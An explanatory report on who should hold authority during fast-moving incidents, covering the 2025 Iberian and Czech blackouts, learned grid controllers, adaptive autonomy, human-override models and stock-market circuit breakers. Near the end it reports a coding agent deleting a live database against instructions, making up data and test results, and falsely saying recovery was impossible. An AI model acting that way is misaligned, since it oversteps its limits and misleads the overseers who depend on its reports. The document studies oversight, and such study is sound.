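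Relays could also trip when the main grid's voltage was within limits. At Granada the transmission voltage was 417.9 kV just before the trip, below the 420 kV limit that applies in most of Europe. Many relays measure voltage on the plant's side of its transformer, where it can be too high even when the grid operator's reading is acceptable. Albustami and colleagues point out that the same mismatch is possible in North America. A standard there requires certain plants to stay connected for one second above 110 per cent of normal voltage, but that threshold applies to the grid's side of the transformer.

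Spain still needed relays. Excessive voltage can ruin transformers that take months to replace, whereas the grid was running again within a day. Each relay protected its own plant, and each owner had a reason to set it cautiously. But no one had both the knowledge and the authority to make sure that hundreds of separately chosen limits worked together.

Load shedding had a different weakness. The panel confirmed that the schemes in both countries worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, in which the frequency falls. In Spain the frequency fell only after overvoltage had disconnected the generators. Disconnecting customers at that point reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. EPRI warns that load shedding can speed up a grid's collapse when the voltage is already too high. Red Eléctrica (2025) also concluded that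 the defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

Nobody in a control room could have understood this incident and chosen a better response in the 22 seconds available, although supporters of human approval can fairly say it is the unforeseen incident they had warned about. It was also less unusual than it first looked. On 18 May 2025, less than three weeks later, North Macedonia had a blackout after its grid ran above its 420 kV limit and all the transformers between its 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped (ENTSO-E, 2026). Engineers can now plan for an overvoltage cascade.

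Albustami and colleagues tested one such plan on four simulated grids, including one that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian cascade. After a fault, their method quickly changes the amount of reactive power that plants and other equipment absorb. It aims to bring the voltage down before the relays' timers run out, even if some have already started. In one simulation, the sudden loss of a large customer immediately pushed the voltage at one plant above the level that starts its relay's timer. Without any response, the relay tripped after 0.16 seconds and nine more plants followed. With the fast response, the relay reset 0.028 seconds before it would have tripped, and no plant disconnected.

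In two-second simulations of 108 such events, there were 1,363 trips without the response and none with it. However, this depended on how long the relays waited before tripping. The fastest equipment in the study took 20 milliseconds to begin acting. Where relays tripped in that time or less, some plants could not be protected by a response of any size, only by changes made before the fault. The simulated relays also reset as soon as the voltage fell below the pickup level. If a relay resets only at a slightly lower voltage, the grid may need much more reactive power in reserve.

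Setting a relay's delay is therefore a decision about authority as well as a technical one. If the delay is too short, the plant disconnects before the grid's own controls can correct the voltage, but if it is too long, the plant's equipment may be damaged. The grid operator and the plant's owner have to agree on the delay beforehand, because neither can intervene in 0.16 seconds.

### The Czech blackout of July 2025

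In the Czech Republic, load shedding failed against the kind of problem it was designed to handle. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) describes about eight minutes of growing trouble followed by a collapse in less than a second.

At 11:51:08 a conductor broke on V411, a 400 kV line carrying about 1,200 MW. Planners had predicted that if this happened, another line, V208, would run at 98.2 per cent of its capacity. But within a minute a large unit at the Ledvice power station developed a boiler fault, and it soon stopped producing power. Smaller plants also went offline, and V208 had to carry more power into the area. Its load reached 126 per cent of capacity by 11:52 and later 143 per cent.

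At 11:59:44 an operator switched off the overloaded line, and its current moved to the two remaining connections. After its set delay of three seconds, a relay opened the first of them, and the second tripped 73 milliseconds later. This left the area as an island with a shortfall of about 1,800 MW. Its frequency fell by as much as one hertz every 0.3 seconds, and the island collapsed within 780 milliseconds, before load shedding could restore the balance. The country lost 28 per cent of its consumption, and oEnergetice.cz's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis* reports that around one million customers were affected.

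Load shedding came too late partly because it is triggered by falling frequency. While the area was still connected to the European grid, that grid held its frequency up, so eight minutes of overload did not start load shedding. By the time the frequency fell, the shortfall was too large. A scheme that disconnected some customers when V208 was badly overloaded might have kept the area connected, though nobody has shown that it would have worked on that day. It would also have cut people off when the operators might still have found another solution.

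People had several minutes to act, and an operator's decision started the final sequence, so the incident doesn't simply show slow people failing and fast machines succeeding. The operator may have had good reason, since an overloaded line can overheat and sag dangerously, and the panel's report does not assign blame. Once the line was off, nobody had time to act again. An automated warning to the operator that disconnecting V208 would probably create an island would have been more useful than any action after 11:59:47.

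### What learned controllers would add

A relay links one measurement to one action, but in both blackouts the right action depended on conditions elsewhere, such as how close other plants were to tripping or how much generation an area would have if it were cut off. Researchers hope that learned controllers can take such conditions into account. Most of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulated grid and gradually favours those that score highly. The finished controller can read hundreds of measurements together and choose a combination of actions within a fraction of a second. In Spain, such a controller might have used the 19 seconds between the first and second large trips to reduce the voltage across the south-west.

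Test results are promising on small grids but less so on larger ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) trained a controller to set generator output during a series of failures, then ran it 1,000 times on each of two standard test grids. Grid size is measured in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The share of runs in which the grid survived was as follows.

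| How the generators were set | 14-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| All at half of maximum output | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| All at maximum output | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| At random | 52.0% | 51.7% |

The learned controller did best on both grids, but on the larger one it beat the rule of running everything at half output by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance in 1,000 runs. Its main advantage is that it did well on both grids, whereas running everything at full output worked on one and was disastrous on the other. An engineer who knew the grid would presumably choose the better rule, so a fairer test would compare the controller with the protection schemes that operators use.

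The gap between small and large grids is wider on harder tasks. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned grid control, the best controller averaged a survival rate of 0.99 on a 14-bus grid. None reached 0.3 in the settings reported for 36-bus and 118-bus grids, which are still far smaller than national grids with thousands of buses.

A learned controller may also optimize the wrong goal effectively. The benchmark *PowerZooJax* (2026) includes a task of reducing the energy lost in a local network while keeping its voltage within limits. A method called SAC lost less energy in every paired run than a rival designed to respect constraints, but it broke the voltage limits more often than any of the other three learned methods. An operator who compared the two on energy losses alone would have chosen SAC.

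In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), learned controllers clearly beat a business-as-usual policy on 500 demand patterns not seen in training, but that policy was a weak baseline. It didn't adjust most generators when demand changed, and most of its poor score came from overloading the one generator that had to make up the difference. The controllers also learned on their own that adjusting voltage is a good way to calm oscillations, as human operators already believed. These tests don't show how the controllers would handle a cascading failure.

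One way to reduce the risk is to have a person correct the controller while it learns. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) reports that this method led to fewer unsafe actions during training but slightly higher energy losses. It also cautions that the training results include the human corrections, so they do not establish that the controller is safe on its own. The controller would need to be safe on its own in an emergency that left nobody time to correct it.

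Training a controller for Spain's grid would also have been difficult, because the simulator it learns from needs the relay settings. Many of the real settings differed from the official requirements, and the grid operator could not see most rooftop solar panels. A controller trained on the official settings would have learned from an inaccurate model of the grid. The calculated response that Albustami and colleagues tested has the same weakness, since even a small error in the voltage at a relay can greatly change how much reserve is needed. Checking the relays, as the panel recommended, would help with either approach and needs no AI.

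An operator that gave a learned controller authority could limit the damage from its mistakes by restricting its actions. The operator might let it adjust reactive power within a set range but not disconnect a line or a town, and leave the ordinary relays in place beneath it. Control-room staff would probably also want a manual override. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, write that staff are traditionally hesitant about automation and that any new tool must let them take manual control if it malfunctions. An override is useful during a slow problem like the Czech overload, but it would have been of little use during the 22 seconds in Spain, so the controller's limits would have had to be right beforehand.

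These studies do not establish whether any grid operator has given a learned controller live authority in emergencies as of 2026. The AI uses that the CIGRE survey found mature mostly inform people's decisions, which suggests such authority would be unusual, but the survey was too small to rule it out.

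## The case for moving authority by a calculated rule

In the Czech overload of July 2025, people had about eight minutes to decide, and then almost no time. Supporters of calculated transfer argue that no fixed allocation of authority is right throughout an incident like that. They would move authority when the expected loss from leaving it in place exceeds the expected loss from moving it, including the disruption caused by the move itself.

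The idea is older than AI agents. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces it to a 1974 project on artificial intelligence in cockpits, sponsored by the US Air Force. The engineers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. The usual guide for dividing the work, a list from 1951, credited people with judgement and improvisation and machines with speed and repetition. The list was little help because either could do many of the tasks acceptably, and a person who normally does a task better than the machine may do it worse when tired or short of time. Adjustable autonomy is the general name for arrangements in which a machine passes decisions to people or takes them back as conditions change.

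The trigger for shifting authority can be an event, a measurement of the person or a prediction about the person. Events are the easiest to use. Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, has a manual mode, a mode in which the operator only presses the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave an operator too little time to respond. But the same event may overload one operator and not another. Heart rate and pupil size are better indicators of an individual's state, but often only after performance has dropped. A prediction could come early enough, but no one has a good enough model of the person to make it.

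Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who objected to letting people decide when to call on automation on the grounds that someone with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task without one. The experiments in Inagaki's review had mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to switch on the automation. In others, leaving the choice to people worked less well when the workload rose suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on.

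### Rejected take-offs and emergency braking

If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must either stop or take off on the remaining power. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Below V1 the pilot should stop, and above it take off and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and start to slow down.

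Inagaki modelled this decision with probabilities. The sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate without reaching a view. A burst tyre or a bird strike, for example, may produce similar symptoms. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Given that an alert has gone off, the model compares the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer does.

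Who should have authority depends on the aircraft's speed. Far below V1, the pilot should have it, presumably because there is still time to check whether the alert is genuine. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might be unable to decide whether the engine has failed, because even a short hesitation can remove the last chance to stop. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation. In the original paper on the model, Inagaki concludes that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

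In an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were more accurate when authority moved between the person and the computer than when only the displays were improved. Inagaki's earlier analysis had favoured replacing the "Engine failure" message with "Go" or "Abort". "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it at a critical moment. The analysis found that pilots could not keep the decision at all times without such a change.

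Inagaki and Sheridan apply similar reasoning to their example of a driver who fails to brake behind a slowing car. Automatic braking prevents a crash if the computer correctly detects both the danger and the driver's inaction, while a warning also needs the driver to respond in time. But if the computer detects a danger that isn't there, a warning is a nuisance, whereas sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision.

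An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the two errors. Suppose that in a million moments when the driver is not braking, 100 are dangerous. The computer detects 95 per cent of dangers and 99 per cent of cases of inaction, and drivers respond in time to 70 per cent of warnings. Automatic braking prevents 94 crashes, and warnings prevent 66. If the computer also wrongly detects danger in one in a thousand safe moments, it brakes needlessly about 990 times. If the nuisance of false warnings is ignored, braking is better than warning only when a crash is more than about 35 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. That figure rises as danger becomes rarer, even if the computer remains just as accurate.

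A computer can reduce false alarms by collecting evidence until the last possible moment, as the F-16's ground collision system does. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting suits automatic action better than warnings, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

### Asking, buying time, then acting

A pilot near V1 has no time to consult anyone, but in a slower incident the machine can try several things in order. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed this approach, described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), after simpler rules failed in their own office. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and helped find speakers.

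At first, each agent learned from examples when to ask its user for a decision. It then waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because its rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

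The researchers replaced these rules with transfer-of-control strategies. Each strategy is a planned sequence of steps that either give the decision to someone, usually for a limited time, or change the arrangements to allow more time. For example, an agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and finally decide itself. To compare strategies, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely each is to respond by a given moment, how much harm delay would do, and how much time a postponement would add and how much disruption it would cause.

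In the records theft, the hospital's software could likewise ask the analyst, cut the server's outside connection if no answer came, and ask again. The wards could still use the server, and the thief could not copy any more records while the analyst investigated.

Buying time does little good if the person is very unlikely to respond or is about to respond anyway, and it helps most between those extremes. Scerri and colleagues prove that no single number of postponements is best in all circumstances. The following figures from their model show how much the best choice varies (higher is better). They assume that a user takes five minutes on average to answer in the office and an hour when away.

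| Situation | Agent decides at once | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide | Ask and wait indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | −277 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | about −60 million |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | about −2 × 10¹⁷ |

The losses in the last column are enormous because the model makes the penalty for waiting grow exponentially, which doesn't happen with real meetings. The other columns are more informative. Asking first nearly triples the value when the user is in the office but adds nothing when the user is away from a large meeting, and postponing that meeting halves the value.

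About ten people used the improved system between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, and about half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled. The agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, the earlier serious mistakes never recurred, and in most of the remaining errors an agent asked the user a few minutes too early. The study had no comparison group and its users included the developers, but it lasted for months and involved real people with other things to do.

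Users also wanted firm limits on the calculation. Some forbade their agents to move a meeting to lunchtime, and others required their agents to ask them in particular situations. The planning program then searched for the best strategy within those limits. The hospital's ban on disconnecting the intensive-care servers could limit a calculation in the same way.

Mirsky and colleagues suggest using such strategies to decide when today's AI agents should act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. They add that the calculation would have to allow for uncertainty about what the agent's tools will do, whether anyone can undo the result and whether a person is available.

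### How long the machine should wait

The simplest strategy that uses both parties is for the machine to ask a person and act if no answer comes in time. The best time limit follows from Scerri and colleagues' formula for this strategy. Let *r* be the chance per second that the person responds, given that they have not responded yet. Let *G* be the value of the person's decision (*Q*ₕ) minus the value of the machine's (*Q*ₘ). Let *W*(*t*) be the total harm from delay up to time *t*, and *W*′(*t*) the harm added by waiting one more second at that point.

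If *r* is constant, the person is still silent after *t* seconds with probability e^(−*rt*). The expected value of waiting up to *T* seconds is then

*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *r* e^(−*rt*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + e^(−*rT*) [*Q*ₘ − *W*(*T*)]

The integral covers the cases in which the person answers before the limit, and the last term covers those in which the machine has to decide. Differentiating with respect to *T*, the total delay costs cancel, leaving

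*V*′(*T*) = e^(−*rT*) [*rG* − *W*′(*T*)]

The factor in front is always positive, so waiting longer helps as long as the bracket is positive. If the marginal loss from delay is rising, the machine should therefore wait while *rG* exceeds *W*′(*t*) and act when the two are equal. Another second of waiting brings a chance *r* of a decision that is better by *G*, so the machine should wait only if the expected gain, *rG*, exceeds the loss from that second of delay.

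Suppose *r* is 0.1 per second, so that the person answers after 10 seconds on average, *G* is 10 units and *W*′(*t*) is 0.05*t*. Then *rG* is 1, and *W*′(*t*) reaches 1 after 20 seconds. The person will have answered by then in about 86 per cent of cases, and in the rest the machine acts. In those remaining cases, waiting has caused a total loss of 10 units, as much as the human decision would have gained. Nobody can recover that loss, so it is irrelevant to whether to wait for a twenty-first second.

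Halving either *r* or *G* halves the limit to 10 seconds. A person who clicks "approve" at once without understanding the request has a high *r* but a *G* close to zero, so there is almost no point in waiting for them, just as there is none in waiting for someone who understands the request but never answers.

If the marginal cost is constant, as when malicious software encrypts the same number of files every second, there is no gradual crossover. The machine should wait indefinitely if *rG* is larger than the cost per second and should not wait at all if it is smaller. In the hospital's encryption attack, the analyst cannot give an informed answer within three minutes, so *r* is practically zero throughout and the calculated rule requires the software to act at once, as pre-authorised action would.

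The formula can also be used to calculate the value of gaining time. Suppose nobody has answered after 20 seconds, and some temporary measure could return the marginal cost of delay to its starting level. Waiting another 20 seconds would then be worth about 5.7 units more than acting immediately, so the measure is worth taking if its drawbacks amount to less than that.

A constant *r* is convenient but unrealistic, because hardly anyone gives a considered answer in the first second. If the person needs four seconds to read the screen, *r* starts at zero, and a machine that checked the rule second by second would act immediately, even if a good answer was likely in the fifth second. To avoid this, the machine would have to compare acting now with waiting for different lengths of time. Scerri and colleagues' planning program does this by considering what might happen after each step. Measured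 takeover times can help estimate a realistic *r*.

### When a person may not manage to override

The waiting rule also assumes that a person who responds gains control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) drops that assumption in its model of a small drone flown by either a person or an autopilot. When the autopilot has control and has not offered to give it up, a person who decides to override it succeeds only with probability *p*, which represents the person's readiness to go through with the override.

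Let *D* be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control, compared with having the person in control. *H* is the cost to the person of taking over, in attention and in risk during the changeover, and *A* is the cost of the machine's part in an agreed handoff. There are three sensible choices. In this example, *H* is 2, *A* is 1 and *D* is 4.

| Choice | Expected cost | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.2 |
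|---|---|---|---|
| Machine keeps control | *D* | 4 | 4 |
| Person attempts an override | *H* + (1 − *p*)*D* | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Both agree to a handoff | *H* + *A* | 3 | 3 |

An attentive person should override the machine, which avoids the penalty for arranging a handoff. If the person is inattentive, the machine should offer to hand over. An attempted override is the worst choice in that case, because it incurs the penalty for intervening and usually leaves the machine in control anyway. In this example, the agreed handoff has only a slightly higher total penalty than the attentive person's override, and that total doesn't depend on *p*.

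A lone override can be the best choice only if *p* is at least *H*/(*H* + *A*), which here is two-thirds. Below that value, the correct rule is to agree on a handoff when *D* exceeds *H* + *A* and otherwise leave the machine in control.

The conditions printed in the paper do not always match this comparison. With *p* = 0.2, *H*/*p* is 10 and *A*/(1 − *p*) is 1.25. Under the main theorem, the machine keeps control only if *D* is below both figures, so at *D* = 2 it hands off at a cost of 3, although keeping control would cost 2. Under the written explanation of the theorem, the machine keeps control whenever *D* is below 10, so at *D* = 4 it keeps control at a cost of 4, although a handoff would cost 3. Anyone using the model should compare the three costs directly.

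The problem also affects how far to trust the paper's simulation, in which the drone descends to a target height in three seconds. In that simulation, *H*/(*H* + *A*) is 0.6, and *p* is below it for 17 of the 30 time steps. Banik and Hovakimyan nevertheless report that the simulated person tries to override the autopilot alone early in the flight, when *p* is 0.3. By the three-way comparison, an attempt by the person alone is never the best choice.

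The paper's switching policy had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the person always had control and 45.6 when the autopilot did. These are reductions of 6 and 11 per cent, although the paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 per cent. A simpler rule that gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target had a cost of 55.3, so a poorly chosen trigger can be worse than never switching. The "person" in these tests was a mathematical controller that corrected errors faster but at a higher cost, and the policy was given *p* in advance.

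### When one error makes another more likely

An AI agent's mistakes during an incident are evidence about what it will do next. If an agent misreads a failed test, it may edit the wrong file, and the output from that edit may mislead it again. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) therefore models each error as temporarily raising the expected rate of new ones.

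An agent makes a state error when it gets the facts wrong, and an action error when it tries something that cannot work or isn't allowed. One recorded coding session contains both. The agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that code it had already inspected lacked a setup step, but the step was there.

In words, the expected rate of errors now equals a base rate plus a contribution from every past error. Each contribution fades as the error gets older, and human checking can reduce it. In symbols,

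λᵢ(*t*) = μᵢ(*e*) + Σⱼ Σₛ φᵢⱼ(*t* − *s*, *e*)

Here λᵢ(*t*) is the expected rate of errors of type *i* at time *t*, μᵢ is the base rate and *e* is the amount of checking. The sums run over both types of error *j* and the times *s* of all past errors of that type. The function φᵢⱼ is how much one past error of type *j* adds to the current rate for type *i*. This is called a Hawkes process, which statisticians also use to model earthquakes and their aftershocks.

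For example, suppose an agent's base rate is one error an hour, and each error raises the expected rate by three an hour, an increase that halves every ten minutes. If the agent made one error ten minutes ago and another just now, its expected rate is 1 + 1.5 + 3, or 5.5 errors an hour. After an hour without further errors, the rate would be almost back to one.

Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict new ones in two sets of records. From AgentLogs, which records coding agents at work, they used 163 sessions from five software projects. They fitted the model on some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. ODCV-Bench, which records agents doing tasks in which their goals conflict with constraints, supplied 950 runs with 9,017 decisions, including 270 failures. For each set, they compared a model that used the error history with one that used only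 the other information, such as the project or the task. The gains from adding the error history are in nats, the unit for the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigned to what actually happened.

| Prediction | Gain from error history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs: when errors occur | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs: when they occur and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
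| ODCV-Bench: whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

All three intervals exclude zero, so the history contained some useful information. If the first figure is a total for the 52 errors, the gain is a modest 0.19 nats or so per error, which means the history raised the probability the model assigned to each error by a factor of about 1.2. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They had tried other specifications first, their error labels are provisional, and the intervals do not account for either problem.

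Better prediction also does not show that one error causes another, because a difficult stretch of work could produce several independent errors. If earlier mistakes are misleading the agent, a person with a fresh view can break the sequence, but if the work is hard, the person will face the same difficulty while knowing less about what has happened so far.

Yan and colleagues tested a learned policy in an entirely simulated project, where it chose how much checking to do and how readily to move control between a person and an AI. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout (higher is better). When a person started in control, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for leaving the person there. A policy trained in the same way but without the timing of past errors scored −97.2 when a person started in control, worse than never handing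 over to the AI.

In further simulations, the researchers raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value. The share of time under human control fell from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent when the AI started in control, and from 99.6 to 19.1 per cent when the person did. When errors had their normal tendency to set off others, errors and bursts of errors increased, and the finished project was worse. The policy was following the calculation, which now assigned supervision a higher cost. But whoever sets the price of a person's time therefore has a large influence over how many errors to accept. A company that counts its analysts' salaries but not the harm to patients would get far too little supervision from such a rule.

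The model moves control by changing the probability of a switch in the next moment. It applies a penalty to each switch, which discourages rapid back-and-forth changes. It cannot trigger an immediate stop. Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need a separate override.

### Estimates in a new kind of incident

These rules depend on estimates of how ready the person is, how often the AI is wrong and how much harm delay does. The estimates are best for events that happen often and worst for a new kind of incident, when the choice matters most. In the waiting example, suppose everything stays the same except that the person answers after 50 seconds on average instead of 10, perhaps because the alarm has woken them. The figures below show the expected gain over acting at once.

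| Longest wait | Answer after 10 s on average | Answer after 50 s on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| 10 s | +5.0 | −0.4 |
| 20 s | +5.7 | −4.4 |
| No limit | +5.0 | −115 |

A machine set to wait 20 seconds on the assumption that the person is alert loses 4.4 units if the person was asleep. A ten-second limit would be sensible for anyone who isn't sure, because it loses only 0.7 units if the person is alert and avoids most of the loss if the person is asleep. The calculation can therefore allow for uncertainty if somebody knows roughly how wrong the estimate might be. The loss without a limit is so large because, in the example, the loss per second keeps rising until the person or the machine decides.

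The harm from delay can be even harder to estimate. At 12:32:30 on the day of the Iberian blackout, the readings in the Spanish control room did not show how close the plants' relays were to tripping, and no formula could have supplied that information. A rule based on those readings would therefore probably have put the harm from waiting another half-minute close to zero.

The quality of the AI's decisions is similarly uncertain, because an agent's record on familiar attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who has studied that record. An attacker who knows the rule could also exploit it, for example by striking at night when the response rate is low, or by causing false alerts until authority moves to whichever side is easier to fool.

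Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees every relevant error promptly. They acknowledge that if detection is delayed, errors could accumulate before anyone takes over, and continuous supervision might then be worth more. They mention a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. It had already made up data and test results. A supervisor who relied on its reports would have counted too few errors, and a rule based on that count would have left the agent in control.

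The evidence that these rules work is also limited. Electric Elves is the main test with people in real use, and its mistakes did little more than waste an hour. Its developers found that small changes to the cost settings hardly affected the agents' behaviour near the values they had chosen, but sometimes altered it sharply at other values. The results for drones and AI agents come from simulations built on the same assumptions as the rules.

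### Estimates hidden in fixed rules

Supporters reply that fixed rules contain the same estimates without stating them. Requiring human approval with no time limit assumes that waiting longer is always worth the harm from delay, while letting a machine act at once assumes that waiting is never worth it. If a security team gives its analyst 20 seconds to veto every disconnection, that limit is right each time only if the analyst is always equally quick and well informed and delay is always equally harmful. The five-minute limit in Electric Elves relied on a similar assumption about every meeting, and it failed when the agent was a much worse judge than its user.

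This is a good reply to anyone who rejects calculation because the numbers are uncertain, since leaving them out doesn't reduce the uncertainty. People can also inspect and dispute a stated estimate. But the reply doesn't address one advantage of a fixed rule, that everyone can know beforehand who will be in charge. Inagaki warns of "automation surprises", in which the machine does different things under conditions that look almost the same to the operator. Operators may also have to watch for failures in the program that moves authority, which adds to their work during the incident. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, considered it necessary for safety to let automation take authority when time is short, but did not assume that people would accept this.

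Even with perfect estimates, people would have to agree on what the rule should minimise. Inagaki describes simulations of a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant, in which the best arrangement depended on whether the aim was to save time or reduce mental workload. Operators finished the emergency procedure soonest on average when the computer acted unless they vetoed it, but their workload was lowest when the computer acted first and told them afterwards.

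Calculation and fixed rules can also work together. In Electric Elves, agents held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and a planning program decided when to close each auction. Conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next, so the researchers replaced the program with three lines of code that waited for bids and then decided. When tested on records of three past auctions, the two versions closed them at similar times. In tests on randomly generated teams, Scerri and colleagues also found that when the harm from delay grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to wait briefly for the best decision-maker to respond, then act.

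V1 works in the same way. It is calculated from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, but during the take-off run the crew only has to compare the aircraft's speed with one number. The hospital could set its time limits like this at the start of each shift, using ten seconds when an analyst is at the screen and zero when the analyst is asleep at home. Staff would know the limit before an attack began, and it would depend on who was available that night.

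## The case for pausing or stopping instead of handing over

Human approval, pre-authorised action and calculated transfer all assign the next decision to a person or an AI. Supporters of pausing think that in some incidents neither should decide yet, because the person is too rushed to choose well and the AI would be choosing without supervision. They would stop the process first and let a person decide once there is time to understand what has happened.

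At the hospital, the software could respond to rapid encryption by making the shared files read-only for ten minutes. Doctors could still open patients' records but could not save new notes, and the malicious software could not encrypt any more files. The pause would be long enough for the analyst, who needs five minutes to understand the attack and decide what to do.

The analyst could also order the freeze personally before the three minutes run out. That decision requires little understanding of the attack, because a mistaken freeze does little more than delay some note-taking. An analyst can recognize within two minutes that ten more would be useful, even without knowing which server to disconnect.

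Stock exchanges have paused trading in this way since 1988 and keep records to the second, so most of the evidence comes from them.

### How stock markets stop and restart

The United States introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987. A presidential commission had argued that a panicking market stops anyway. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges with advisers from six financial firms, quotes the commission's warning about "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

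Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index is 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. Each of the shorter halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m. A central data processor checks the index every second and sends a message when the index falls to one of these levels, and the exchanges halt trading in every share.

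The restart is also automatic, and nobody has to certify that the market as a whole is ready. After 15 minutes, the exchange that lists a share holds an auction to find a new price, and other exchanges generally wait for that auction before trading the share.

In March 2020, people still had to halt trading by hand in S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date. Staff at CME, the Chicago exchange where these futures trade, listened to a conference call with the stock exchanges and stopped futures trading about a minute after each stock market halt began. About 4,400 contracts traded in that time. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its futures five minutes before the stock market reopens, so that their prices can guide the auctions.

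Individual shares have a separate system of price bands, which blocks trades too far from the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5 per cent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28 per cent of shares on the two main US exchanges had such a pause in March 2020, compared with 1.4 per cent that January.

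In 2026 there were rule changes for overnight trading and for resuming trading after a halt. In August the SEC, the US market regulator, approved temporary price bands for overnight trading. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes the proposed bands as 20 per cent either side of the reference prices, with no automatic pauses. The listing exchange may instead choose to halt a share for the rest of the night, so stopping a share would depend on somebody's judgement when the fewest people are watching. The exchanges expected preparations for the longer hours to begin on 6 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026). In November, IEX, a smaller exchange, changed its rule for resuming trading after a 20 per cent halt, according to the SEC's list of filings.

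South Korea has used its halts far more often. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains that trading stops for 20 minutes once the KOSPI index has been down 8 per cent for more than a minute, and a ten-minute auction follows. The same happens at 15 per cent, and at 20 per cent the market closes for the day. The halt on 26 June was the fifth of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The Korea Times reported another on 13 July. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) describes a halt on 15 October that stopped both the KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ market.

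Halts also occurred on 28 and 29 July. The Korea Times reported that investors were selling chip-makers' shares on the second day because they doubted that technology companies' heavy spending on AI would pay off. A pause gives people time to think about news like that, but they may still sell.

### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide trading halt had been triggered only once, in 1997, before it was triggered four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

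| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

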